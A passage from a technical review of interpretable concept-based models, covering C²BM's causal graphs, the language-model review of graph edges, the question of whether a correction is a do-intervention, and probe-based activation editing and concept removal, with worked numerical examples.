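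Barbiero and Termine worked on both the Causal CGM and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, a paper from the same year that contains the most direct published criticism. There, De Felice and colleagues object that Concept Graph Models "capture only associations rather than causal relations" and are therefore vulnerable to spurious correlations, which is close to what Dominici and colleagues had conceded. The dispute is over whether it is enough to see how a model reasons, or whether that reasoning must also follow the causes in the world. De Felice and colleagues argue that it must, but they left the Causal CGM out of their experiments, so their paper does not measure how much harm the associations do.

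*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* groups the Causal CGM with methods that analyse causes only after conventional training, but this doesn't fit well, because Dominici and colleagues train it with forced values and reward it for responding to them. Both the Causal CGM and the paper's own method limit their claims to effects inside the model, but they treat related concepts differently. The paper's method holds all other concepts fixed when it replaces one concept's vector, and it trains the model so that each concept contributes separately to the output. That makes it easier to say how much one concept contributes, but the user would learn nothing about makeup from an edit to lipstick.

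No independent replication of the Causal CGM results appears to have been published by October 2026. Related designs give people more control over the arrows. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), corrections also pass from parent concepts to their children, and during training a person can forbid one concept from being a parent of another or choose which concepts are roots. Designers of a Causal CGM can similarly fix some entries of the matrix from expert knowledge and let training set the rest.

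A user could forbid the arrow from "wearing lipstick" to "heavy makeup", so that forcing lipstick on would leave the rest of the makeup unchanged. But the model uses the same graph when a user corrects a mistaken prediction, so correcting a missed lipstick would no longer raise its estimate of heavy makeup.

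## Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models: a graph meant to match the world

A Causal CGM's graph can show accurately how the model reasons even if its arrows contradict medical knowledge. De Felice and colleagues also want models to be causally reliable, meaning that the structure of a model's reasoning is consistent with the mechanisms that produce the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose a network predicts whether a coloured numeral is odd or even from two concepts, its number and its colour. A user can see both arrows, but the network isn't causally reliable, because colour doesn't make a number odd or even.

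"Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models", presented at NeurIPS in 2025, introduces a model called C²BM. Its graph comes from outside the network, and corrections travel down the arrows, as in a Causal CGM. An edit therefore changes the right concepts only if the arrows are right and the concepts that ought to change all lie downstream of the edited one.

### Linear equations whose weights depend on the input

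De Felice and colleagues explain the model with "Asia", a small textbook network about lung disease. Its eight yes-or-no variables include smoking, bronchitis, lung cancer, tuberculosis, anomalies on an X-ray and breathlessness. One variable, "either", records whether the patient has lung cancer or tuberculosis. With breathlessness as the label, the model works as follows:

1. The program keeps only the variables upstream of the label. It drops "X-ray anomalies", because nothing in the graph leads from there to breathlessness.
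2. An encoder computes one vector for each remaining variable from the input. These vectors stand in for the background terms of a structural causal model.
3. For a variable with no causes in the graph, such as smoking, a small network turns its vector directly into a prediction.
4. For every other variable, a small network turns its vector into one weight per parent, and the variable's score is the weighted sum of its parents' values.

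For breathlessness, the last step gives

breathlessness = σ(θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × either)

where σ turns the sum into a probability. A user can read the equation, because each arrow has a weight. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ differ from patient to patient, so a set of straight-line equations can follow a curved relationship. The paper proves that this makes the model as flexible as an ordinary neural network, whatever the graph.

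That flexibility also means that the graph determines which variables can affect which others, but not how. In one patient's calculation shown in the paper, the model predicts lung cancer with a probability of 0.99 but predicts no breathlessness, because the negative weight on "either" outweighs the positive weight on bronchitis. Lung disease therefore counts against breathlessness for this patient, although in the textbook network it makes breathlessness more likely. If the weights were 2 for bronchitis and −4 for "either", with both values at 1, the probability of breathlessness would be σ(−2) = 0.12. If a doctor then set "either" to absent, the weights would stay the same, because they come from the input, and the probability would rise to σ(2) = 0.88. The edit would move breathlessness in the wrong direction even though the arrow is right. De Felice and colleagues don't claim to recover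 the true equations, but they do claim that the graph and the approximate equations are enough to compute reliable interventions. This patient is a reason to check that claim.

Without any edits, C²BM predicted labels about as accurately as the other models on nine datasets. It had an advantage over some of them when concepts were missing. With only the smoking and breathlessness concepts left in the Asia dataset, it got 70.8% of labels right, against 56.0% for a CBM with a linear label predictor, 61.8% for an SCBM and 71.0% for an ordinary network. The vectors make up for the missing concepts by carrying other information from the input, which the user can't see in the graph.

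### A search algorithm and a language model build the graph

An expert can supply the graph, but De Felice and colleagues also offer a way to build it automatically. The algorithm, Greedy Equivalence Search, starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a score for how well the graph fits the data. When no addition helps, it removes links in the same way.

Data alone can't determine the direction of many links, for the same reason that an SCBM's covariance can't separate cause from effect. They can when two otherwise unrelated causes share an effect. The algorithm draws an arrow where the data determine the direction and a plain line elsewhere.

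A language model then reviews the plain lines. For each one, the program finds ten web pages and ten abstracts of scientific papers, cuts them into passages and gives the model the five most relevant. The model must choose whether changing the first concept would change the second, changing the second would change the first, or there is no causal relationship. The program asks ten times and takes the most common answer. If that answer is "no relationship", it deletes the line.

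The researchers tested this on networks whose true graphs they knew, with 10,000 samples from each. Errors in this table are missing, reversed, undirected or invented links. The flat graph is the one an ordinary CBM implies, with an arrow from every concept directly to the label.

| Network | True links | Errors in the flat graph | After the search | After the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
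| Coloured digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in human cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance risk) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (summer hail in Colorado) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The learned graphs are far better than the flat one, but the error counts don't show which kinds of errors remain. The paper also gives a weighted score in which an invented arrow counts as 1, a reversed one as 1/3, a missing one as 1/4 and a correct link without a direction as 1/5. After the search, Sachs scored 3.4, which is exactly 17 × 1/5, so the search had found all 17 links but none of their directions. After the language model's step, the seven remaining errors scored 1.83. Since that step can't add links, those errors must be six real links that the language model deleted and one that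 it pointed the wrong way. It directed the other ten correctly.

The Sachs result may also overstate how well the method would work on a new problem, where researchers won't have a paper that contains the answer. The network takes its name and subject from a 2005 paper by Sachs and colleagues, which was among the documents the language model could consult. Without documents, 12 errors remained instead of 7.

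On Hailfinder, the 22 errors received a score of 11. Even if most were reversals, the total could be that high only if at least six of the links don't exist in the true network. The language model's step changed neither number. De Felice and colleagues also tried three different language models with four kinds of prompt. The newest, GPT-5, reduced the errors on Sachs to an average of 3, but every combination left Hailfinder at 21.5. This is probably because the language model reviews only the lines that the search leaves undirected, so it can't restore a missing link or remove an arrow the search has already drawn.

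Language models did badly without the search. When asked about every pair of variables in Insurance, one got all 351 wrong, while random guessing would get 117 wrong. The amount of data also matters. With 100 samples instead of 10,000, the full procedure made 15 errors on Sachs and 56 on Hailfinder.

All these tests also assume that the dataset contains every relevant variable. Real data often have hidden common causes, such as a hospital that treats sicker patients and also uses a different scanner. The paper leaves these to future work.

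### What a wrong arrow does to a correction

If the graph is missing an arrow between two concepts, correcting the first can't update the second through that link. Without the arrow from smoking to bronchitis, for example, reporting that the patient smokes leaves the estimate for bronchitis at 0.32 when it should be 0.60, and the estimate for breathlessness at 0.29 when it should be 0.46. The one remaining error in Asia's learned graph is a missing arrow to tuberculosis from travel to Asia, so correcting the patient's travel history can't change the estimate for tuberculosis.

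An invented arrow lets a correction reach a concept that it shouldn't reach by that route. It may do little harm if the arrows from the true causes are also there, because training can set its weight close to zero. It does more harm if it replaces an arrow from a true cause. Suppose the graph has an arrow into bronchitis from yellow fingers instead of from smoking. Setting yellow fingers to true would then raise the probability of bronchitis from 0.32 to 0.52. This is wrong if the question is what would happen if we stained the patient's fingers, since dye doesn't inflame the lungs. But if the doctor is reporting that she has seen stained fingers, 0.52 is the probability that conditioning gives.

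A reversed arrow causes both problems, as it did for the Causal CGM on dSprites.

De Felice and colleagues weight an invented arrow four times as heavily as a missing one, because an invented arrow can introduce spurious correlations, while a missing arrow is the "more conservative" mistake. That weighting suits someone who worries mainly about unintended changes to other concepts. A doctor who makes corrections to save time may prefer the opposite weighting, since every missing arrow leaves her more concepts to check by hand.

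The paper also tests what happens when the graph is wrong. The researchers flipped, added or removed a growing share of the links and measured label accuracy, which hardly changed. Between altering 5% of the links and altering all of them, it fell from 71.8% to 70.2% on Asia, from 65.1% to 65.0% on Sachs and from 74.0% to 72.4% on Hailfinder. They present this as robustness, which is useful to anyone who only wants predictions. But it also means that a C²BM with a badly wrong graph looks about as accurate as one with a good graph until somebody edits a concept. The paper doesn't repeat the test with concept corrections, where the damage would show.

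### Correcting from the root causes down

The main experiment on corrections compared C²BM with two ordinary CBMs, a concept embedding model and an SCBM. The networks with known graphs have no images, so the researchers made inputs by compressing each example's true values with a small neural network and mixing the result half and half with random noise, which left many mistakes to correct. They replaced predicted concepts with true values level by level, starting at the top of the graph. After each round, they measured accuracy on the uncorrected variables downstream, including the label, averaged over five training runs.

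C²BM gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than the other models. This advantage came from its accuracy on the concepts, since correcting a single concept improved label accuracy by similar amounts in all the models. The models had similar accuracy before any corrections. Averaged over all the variables, it was 78.4% for C²BM and 78.6% for the SCBM on Insurance, and 71.9% and 69.5% on Hailfinder.

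The order of corrections favours C²BM, which can only send changes downstream. A root cause has nothing upstream, so C²BM loses nothing when someone corrects one. The score also leaves out upstream variables, so the SCBM would get no credit for correctly revising its estimate of smoking after a correction to bronchitis. De Felice and colleagues call their order the only one "aligned with real-world causal-effect relationships", but users have other reasons for choosing what to correct. A doctor corrects whatever she knows, which is often a symptom or a test result. The choice also has a large effect on error. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good policy for choosing concepts halved the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 for random choices.

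The SCBM was also the only competing model that could change uncorrected concepts. The researchers used the version with one covariance matrix shared by all inputs, although Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the version that predicts a new matrix for each input.

The results on real images need extra caution. For the chest X-rays, GPT-4o proposed the concepts and a model that compares images with text labelled them, so the "true values" are another model's outputs. There is no known graph either, so the researchers decided which variables counted as downstream using the graph from their own procedure.

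### Digits whose colours change sides

De Felice and colleagues say that another advantage of C²BM over the SCBM is that a correction affects only causally related concepts, while in an SCBM it also changes concepts through spurious correlations. They tested this kind of correlation with coloured handwritten digits. In training, the odd digits are green and the even ones are red or blue, and at test time the colours are swapped. The concepts are number, colour and parity, with parity as the label.

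The search algorithm linked colour and parity, as it should have, because the two were perfectly correlated in the training data. The language model then removed the link. Before any corrections, all the models, including C²BM, still failed on the new colours because their encoders had learned to infer parity from colour. After the researchers corrected the number, C²BM reached about 90% accuracy on parity, the largest improvement of any model. The other models still had a direct connection from colour to parity, which kept biasing their predictions towards the wrong answer.

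This is good evidence for a graph that draws on outside knowledge. The training data contain no even green digits, so a model that uses both number and colour has to extrapolate to judge the parity of a green 4. Extrapolating correctly requires the knowledge that colour is irrelevant, which both people and the language model could supply.

The number determines parity, so a model that relied on the number alone would score 100% rather than 90%. The errors probably come from the weights, which the network computes from an image with an unfamiliar combination of colour and shape. Deleting the arrow from colour to parity doesn't stop colour from influencing the weights. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar inputs can distort the vectors and therefore the equations.

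The experiment doesn't show that corrections in an SCBM spread through spurious correlations. Correcting the colour would test this directly, since a model that had linked colour and parity would then move parity the wrong way. But correcting the colour had no effect on parity accuracy in any model, perhaps because the models already predicted colour correctly. The networks with known graphs can't show it either, because their training and test data come from the same distribution. Correlations learned in training still hold at test time, so an SCBM that uses them is using good evidence. The researchers also didn't count how many unrelated concepts each model changed after a correction.

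The claim about C²BM depends on the graph being correct. On Hailfinder, at least six false links would carry corrections between variables that are not directly connected in the true network. On the digits, only the language model's review removed the spurious link, and the question it had to answer was easy. It is harder to judge whether a pneumothorax causes some other finding on a chest X-ray, and a mistake there would put a spurious link back into the graph as a causal one.

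### The hiring example

The third experiment concerns a do-intervention. From the CelebA photographs, De Felice and colleagues built a story about a hiring manager who needs an actor with a pointy nose but prefers attractive applicants. They defined two new attributes:

- "qualified" is true if the person is attractive, or wears both heavy makeup and lipstick;
- "should be hired" is true if the person is qualified and has a pointy nose.

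"Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models" measures how much "should be hired" changes, on average, when "attractive" is forced on and then off. It then repeats the measurement with "qualified" fixed by a do-intervention. In C²BM, this cuts the only path from "attractive" to "should be hired", the same kind of blocking that Dominici and colleagues used.

| Model | Effect of "attractive" before fixing "qualified" | After |
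|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear label predictor | 12.3 | 21.9 |
| CBM, non-linear label predictor | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| SCBM | 30.9 | 14.8 |
| C²BM | not compared here | 0.0 |

The figures are in percentage points. The zero follows from the design, as it did for the Causal CGM. In the linear CBM, the effect was even larger after the researchers fixed "qualified".

The downstream-only rule is right for this purpose. The person making the edit wants to know how decisions would change if the manager stopped applying his biased idea of who is qualified. Setting "qualified" by hand should not change whether anyone in the photographs is attractive, and in C²BM it doesn't. An SCBM would treat the forced value as evidence and revise its estimate of "attractive" to match.

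As with gender in the Causal CGM, though, a zero doesn't prove equal treatment. The network still computes the weights for "should be hired" from the photograph, and those weights could differ between attractive and unattractive faces. A fairer test would compare decisions across real applicants after fixing "qualified". The researchers also wrote the hiring rules, so they knew there was exactly one path to block. In a real company, a preference for attractive applicants might also affect who gets an interview or who learns about the job.

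### Is a correction a do-intervention?

C²BM treats a correction as a do-intervention, so when the doctor reports bronchitis, it leaves the probability of smoking at 0.30, where conditioning would raise it to 0.56. Its estimates for smoking's other effects don't change either. Suppose 10% of smokers like this patient have lung cancer, and 1% of non-smokers. Before the report, the probability of lung cancer is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. After it, the probability should be 0.56 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.01, or about 0.06, which might be enough to justify a scan, but C²BM would still show 0.037. Lung cancer also contributes to breathlessness in the Asia graph, so C²BM's prediction of the label misses some of the evidence too.

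The loss is largest when the doctor corrects an effect. Most of what doctors observe is effects, and diagnosis means reasoning from those effects to their causes, which a downstream-only rule leaves out. In the Asia example, she can't correct "X-ray anomalies" at all, because the program has deleted the variable. Suppose lung disease has a probability of 0.06, and the X-ray shows anomalies in 98% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Learning that the X-ray is abnormal should raise the probability of lung disease to 0.56 and make breathlessness more likely too. Under the downstream-only rule, neither probability would change, even if the program had kept the variable.

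The digit example has the same problem. In its graph, number determines parity. Suppose the model assigns a smudged digit a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 2, and someone reports that the number is even. The digit must then be a 2, but C²BM changes the parity to even and still predicts a 7.

So whether a correlation misleads depends on where it comes from:

| Why the concepts go together | Reported concept | Other concept | Should the other concept change? | Does it in C²BM? |
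|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported concept is a cause | Smoking | Bronchitis | Yes | Yes |
| The reported concept is an effect | Bronchitis | Smoking | Yes | No |
| They share a cause | Bronchitis | Yellow fingers | Yes | No |
| An accident of the training data | Colour | Parity | No | No, if the graph omits the link |

The "yes" entries assume that the input leaves some doubt about the other concept. The downstream-only rule prevents the damage in the last row, but it also blocks the two useful changes above it. That damage comes from using the link between colour and parity. Deleting the link would give a model that conditions the same protection, and the model could still infer the digit from the parity.

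Researchers disagree about which rule corrections should follow. Chen and Zhao, who side with De Felice and colleagues, argue that an expert's time is expensive, so her edits should spread through the causal structure. They take the distribution of the label under an intervention as the correct answer, and their theoretical results give conditions under which their model comes closer to that distribution than an earlier model does. But if the expert is reporting a diagnosis, a model can be close to that distribution and still be wrong about the patient. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* instead defines the result of a correction as the joint probability of the label and all the remaining concepts, including any that cause the corrected ones, given the input and the true values supplied.

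In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) distinguish corrections, which fix a model's mistakes, from do-interventions, which can help to estimate a concept's average effect on the label. Barbiero and one coauthor, Termine, also worked on C²BM. The paper doesn't address whether a correction should revise the causes of the corrected concept, but its distinction makes it harder to justify one rule for both kinds of edit.

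The best argument for the downstream-only rule is that reasoning from effects to causes depends on base rates, which vary from place to place. Suppose a model learned from the patients in the example, 30% of whom smoke, and a clinic then uses it where only 10% smoke. Smoking has the same effect there, so a smoker still has bronchitis with probability 0.6. But a patient with bronchitis at the clinic smokes with probability 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25. For that patient, a model that conditions on its training data would raise the probability of smoking from 0.30 to 0.56. C²BM would leave it at 0.30, which is closer to the correct 0.25. De Felice and colleagues argue that causal structure helps a model generalise across this kind of change. If the clinic knows its own base rate, however, it can put that into the model and condition correctly.

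How good a learned graph is also depends on the choice of rule. Conditioning doesn't need the directions of the arrows, because graphs that can't be distinguished using the data can all represent the same probabilities. When someone reports a fact about the proteins in Sachs, the language model's changes make the graph worse, because the search algorithm had found all 17 links and the language model deleted six of them. When someone asks what would happen if a drug blocked one of the proteins, the directions are essential, and the language model's ten correct arrows are a large improvement.

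C²BM could in principle support both uses. Its training objective writes the joint probability of the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents and the input. The autoregressive CBM uses the same kind of product, but there each variable depends on everything earlier in the list instead of only its parents. The importance weights that Havasi and colleagues introduced would therefore work here too when the doctor reports a fact, and the program would skip them for a question about treatment. The result would be approximate, because two causes that are unrelated in the graph can become related once the model is given an image that both affected. De Felice and colleagues didn't test such a version.

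The program would still need information about which of the two the user wants, and the edit alone may not provide it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports experiments where experts and lay people could change a model's concepts. Concept recall, the share of truly present concepts that the model marks as present, fell at first and began to rise only from the fourth edit. The paper interprets this as people trying out values before they corrected them. Participants made only two or three edits on average, so there is little evidence for the later rise. But if people do explore first, a program that treats every edit as a report would revise its estimate of whether a patient smokes when a doctor changes the bronchitis entry just to see what it does.

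## Editing a hidden layer through concept probes

Most trained networks have neither a layer of named concepts nor a graph. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, turns an image into a few hundred numbers at each hidden layer, and none of them is labelled "bronchitis". A person can still edit a concept in such a network with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from the hidden activations. A program changes the activations until the probe's prediction matches the value the person entered, and the later layers then run on the changed activations.

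Many different changes to the hidden layer would make the probe give the desired output, and they affect other concepts differently. The rule for picking one therefore determines how much the edit affects those concepts, even if nobody chose the rule for that reason.

### Reading a concept and writing it back

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a method that works on any trained network:

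1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z of one hidden layer. This needs only a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. Take the list of wanted concept values, c′, and search for the activations z′ that minimise λ × L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).
3. Run the remaining layers on z′ to get the new prediction.

L is the cross-entropy error between the probe's readings and the wanted values, d is the Euclidean distance between the old and new activations, and λ weights the first term relative to the second. In the paper's illustration, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter. A user changes the readings for concepts such as "fierce" and "timid", and the prediction changes to grizzly bear.

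The list c′ needs an entry for every concept, and for those the person didn't edit, Laguna and colleagues used the probe's original readings. If the probe's reading for smoking is 0.30, the target is also 0.30, and the cross-entropy for that concept is lowest when the reading doesn't move. The objective therefore penalises any change in an unedited concept. This is a softer form of the overwriting rule in an ordinary CBM, because a small λ lets the other readings drift if that makes the edit shorter.

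Like overwriting, it suits a test of how much the network relies on one concept, but not a doctor's report. The method would accept other target values in c′, though. A program could work out what the other concepts should become, using an SCBM for a report or a causal graph for a question about treatment. The experiments in this paper use only the original readings.

### Results on ordinary networks

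Laguna and colleagues call a network intervenable if its label error falls when people supply true concept values. Ordinary networks were intervenable on synthetic data, the AwA2 animal images and CIFAR-10. But on synthetic data whose labels depended only on the concepts, corrections helped a concept bottleneck model (CBM) considerably more.

On chest X-rays, the edits to an ordinary network didn't help. The experiment used 54,276 X-rays from a Boston hospital, with 13 findings such as pneumonia and fracture as concepts. The label was whether the X-ray showed any finding, so the true findings should have been very informative. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network didn't rely strongly on these concepts. A successful probe doesn't rule that out, because *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection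 to the network's output.

Their remedy is to retrain the layers above the edit. They set a random half of the concepts to their true values, edit the activations to match, and train the later layers to predict the right label from the edited activations. On the X-rays, the retrained network responded to corrections better than a CBM did. Its label ROC-AUC before any corrections was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the CBM. On the synthetic data, retraining still worked with about 50 labelled examples. On the bird photographs, retraining made predictions without corrections visibly worse.

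All these results concern the label. The experiments don't measure how far the unedited concepts moved. The retraining can't change how far they moved, because it leaves the probe and the edited layer unchanged.

The paper shows that the edits can produce unusual activations. On synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed close to the originals with λ = 0.2, but many fell outside the originals' range with λ = 0.4. The main experiments used λ = 0.8. Larger values made corrections more effective, so a user has to balance the strength of an edit against its plausibility.

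### Why other concepts move

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and each probe's score is a weighted sum of them. The first probe has weights (1, 0), so its score is the first activation. The second has weights (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two weight vectors is 0.6, so their directions overlap.

Suppose someone wants to raise the first score by 2. The first activation must rise by 2, but the second can change by any amount. This table compares three ways of choosing that change.

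| Rule | Change in activations | Change in second score | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest edit | (2, 0) | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 2 |
| Hold the second score fixed | (2, −1.5) | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0 | 2.5 |
| Least Mahalanobis distance | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | 2.24 |

The shortest edit that changes the first score also moves the second, because both probes use the first activation. Holding the second score fixed requires an extra change to cancel this movement. The edit then becomes 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as long, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two probe directions. This factor is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and 3.2 for ρ = 0.95. Changing one concept's score while holding a closely related one fixed can therefore push the activations far from those the later layers received in training.

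Laguna and colleagues' objective falls between the first two rows. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures here use the squared error of each score instead of the cross-entropy, along with the squared distance. With λ = 0.8, the first score rises by only 0.80 and the second by 0.32. With λ = 10, they rise by 1.74 and 0.14. As λ grows, the edit approaches (2, −1.5).

The third row measures distance relative to how the activations normally vary. Mahalanobis distance counts a change as small if it follows a common pattern in the data and large if it goes against one. Suppose each activation has variance 1 across the training data and their covariance is 0.5:

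Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

When the first activation is high, the second tends to be high too. The squared Mahalanobis length of an edit δ is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is 5.33 for (2, 0), 12.33 for (2, −1.5) and 4 for (2, 1). By this measure, (2, 1) is the shortest edit that raises the first score by 2, although it moves the second score the most of the three.

### The distance decides what spreads

All three edits are instances of one formula. Let w₁ be the weights of the edited probe and wₖ those of another, and measure the squared length of an edit as δᵀMδ for some matrix M. The shortest edit that raises the first score by t is

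δ = t × M⁻¹w₁ / (w₁ᵀM⁻¹w₁)

and it changes the other score by

t × (wₖᵀM⁻¹w₁) / (w₁ᵀM⁻¹w₁)

For Euclidean distance, M is the identity matrix, and the fraction depends only on the overlap between the weights. For Mahalanobis distance, M⁻¹ = Σ, so the numerator is the covariance between the two scores and the denominator is the variance of the first. In the example, the covariance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 and the variance is 1, so the second score rises by 2 × 1.0 = 2.0.

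An SCBM uses this formula to update the mean of an uncorrected logit. The edit with the least Mahalanobis distance is therefore Gaussian conditioning applied to activations, and choosing this distance means treating the edit as a report of the concept's value.

Σ describes how activations vary across all images, whereas the recommended SCBM predicts a covariance for each image. An edit based on Σ therefore raises the second score by 2.0 whether the image shows the second concept clearly or not at all.

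Euclidean distance depends on how the network stores its information, so it isn't a neutral alternative. Suppose an engineer rewrote the example network so that the second activation held its old value minus half of the first, and the next layer added that half back. The network's predictions would stay the same. The first probe would still have weights (1, 0), but the second would need weights (1.0, 0.8) to give its old scores. The shortest edit would still be (2, 0), but it would now raise the second score by 2.0 instead of 1.2.

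Laguna and colleagues saw this sensitivity when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activation vectors. With cosine distance, corrections to the ordinary networks helped less on the synthetic data and slightly lowered the label's ROC-AUC on AwA2. Laguna and colleagues suggest choosing a distance that suits the network's activations, and the formula implies that it should also suit the purpose of the edit.

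### An inner product for concepts that can vary separately

An inner product is the rule that defines lengths and angles in a space, so choosing one amounts to choosing M. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for an inner product under which an edit to one concept leaves unrelated concepts alone. They study the last step of a language model, where the model has turned the text so far into a vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y:

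P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

They represent a concept as a direction among the word vectors. The male-to-female direction, for example, is roughly γ("queen") − γ("king"), averaged over many such pairs. They then show that ordinary angles between these directions have no fixed meaning, because multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the text vectors to compensate can change the angles while leaving every probability the same. The engineer's rewrite is a special case of this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the claim that networks represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

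Park and colleagues base the angles between concept directions on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male-to-female and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, since a word can't be made French and Russian independently. They define a causal inner product as one in which the directions of any two separable concepts are at right angles.

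Finding it directly would take the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, the value of one separable concept says nothing about the value of another. Learning that the word is French, for example, doesn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products that includes

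⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. The derivation leaves one free number for each dimension of the space, and they set these to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them. The assumption concerns words drawn evenly from the vocabulary. They acknowledge that in ordinary text separable concepts may well be correlated, as they would be if French texts were mostly about men.

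The direction to add to the text vector is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the concept's direction. An edit δ changes the raw score of word y by δᵀγ(y), and the variance of these changes over the vocabulary is δᵀCov(γ)δ, which serves as the edit's squared length. Park and colleagues' edit therefore makes the wanted change in one concept while disturbing the relative scores of all the words as little as possible. In the two-probe example, any inner product that makes the two directions perpendicular gives the edit (2, −1.5).

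In a test on the language model LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions often made sense. For example, capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns and English doesn't. Editing the hidden layer for the text "Long live the" in the male-to-female direction made "queen" replace "king" as the most probable next word. Across the test texts, the same edit hardly changed the preference between "King" and "king".

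The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against this paper and a related one that the same geometry appears "practically everywhere", even where it shouldn't. This is partly because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2's vectors, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016. The steering test is better evidence because it checks what an edit does to other concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that it is hard to isolate one concept from pairs of words alone. The inner product is still in use. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, applies it to concepts in several languages.

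Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can occur in any combination, even if one causes the other. Smokers and non-smokers can each have bronchitis or not, so smoking and bronchitis are separable, and an edit to one should leave the other alone. That is right for rewriting a sentence about a patient so that he smokes, but if the edit is meant to show what smoking would do to him or to report that he smokes, bronchitis should become more likely. Park and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to the intermediate layers, where Laguna and colleagues make their edits.

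### Separating the directions instead

Another way to stop an edit from spreading is to change the concept directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses concept activation vectors, which point from activations without a concept to activations with it. In the CelebA photographs, "beard" and "necktie" often occur together, so their vectors point in similar directions. Adding the necktie vector to a face's activations can therefore also add a moustache.

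They train all the vectors together with this loss:

loss = (error in fitting each concept) + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept's vector, and CCᵀ contains the dot products between them, so the second term is zero only when every pair is perpendicular. If α is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer correspond to their concepts. With a suitable α, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular on CelebA and on synthetic birds, and they separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. In steering tests, the new vectors added a necktie with less effect on correlated concepts than the original vectors had.

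Concepts with perpendicular directions can still be correlated. If two concepts had the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example, their scores would still have a covariance of 0.5 across the data. This method stops an edit to one concept from changing the other's score, but leaves the correlation in the activations. That suits a user who adds a necktie to a picture, but not one who reports a necktie that the network missed.

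Users can also choose which pairs of concepts to separate by giving those pairs larger weights in the second term. The weights are symmetric, like the covariance of an SCBM, so users can't use them to make edits spread in only one direction between two concepts.

### Probes that pick up the neighbouring concept

The calculations so far assume that each probe reads its concept correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can also rely on features of a correlated concept, even when its own concept's features are enough for perfect accuracy.

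A probe trained to detect one concept can also use a correlated one, because training favours a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the first activation records a person's profession and the second their gender, and the examples nearest the boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A gender probe with weights (0, 1) puts them at a distance of 1. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) put them at 1.4, so training favours those weights, even though the probe's output then depends on profession as well as gender. The correlation has to hold only for the examples nearest the boundary. A person at (−1, 3), where the two features disagree, is still classified correctly.

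Holding a probe's score fixed to protect a concept can instead change that concept. Suppose a probe for a concept has weights (0.6, 0.8), but the network itself reads the concept only from the second activation. The shortest edit, (2, 0), raises the probe's score by 1.2 but doesn't affect the concept. The edit that holds the score fixed, (2, −1.5), lowers the concept by 1.5, and the probe doesn't detect the change.

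### Removing a concept

The same fault does more harm when people try to delete a concept. A common method, iterative null-space projection, trains a probe, removes the part of every activation vector along the probe's direction, and repeats with a new probe until no probe can detect the concept.

Suppose two people with the same profession but different genders have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses only the first activation treated the two people alike before the removal but not after it. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a fair classifier becoming unfair, and they prove that later rounds of projection can't undo the mixing.

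For their experiments, they trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so that the classifiers didn't use it. Removing the concept should then have changed nothing. Their four datasets were:

- pairs of sentences, where the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never";
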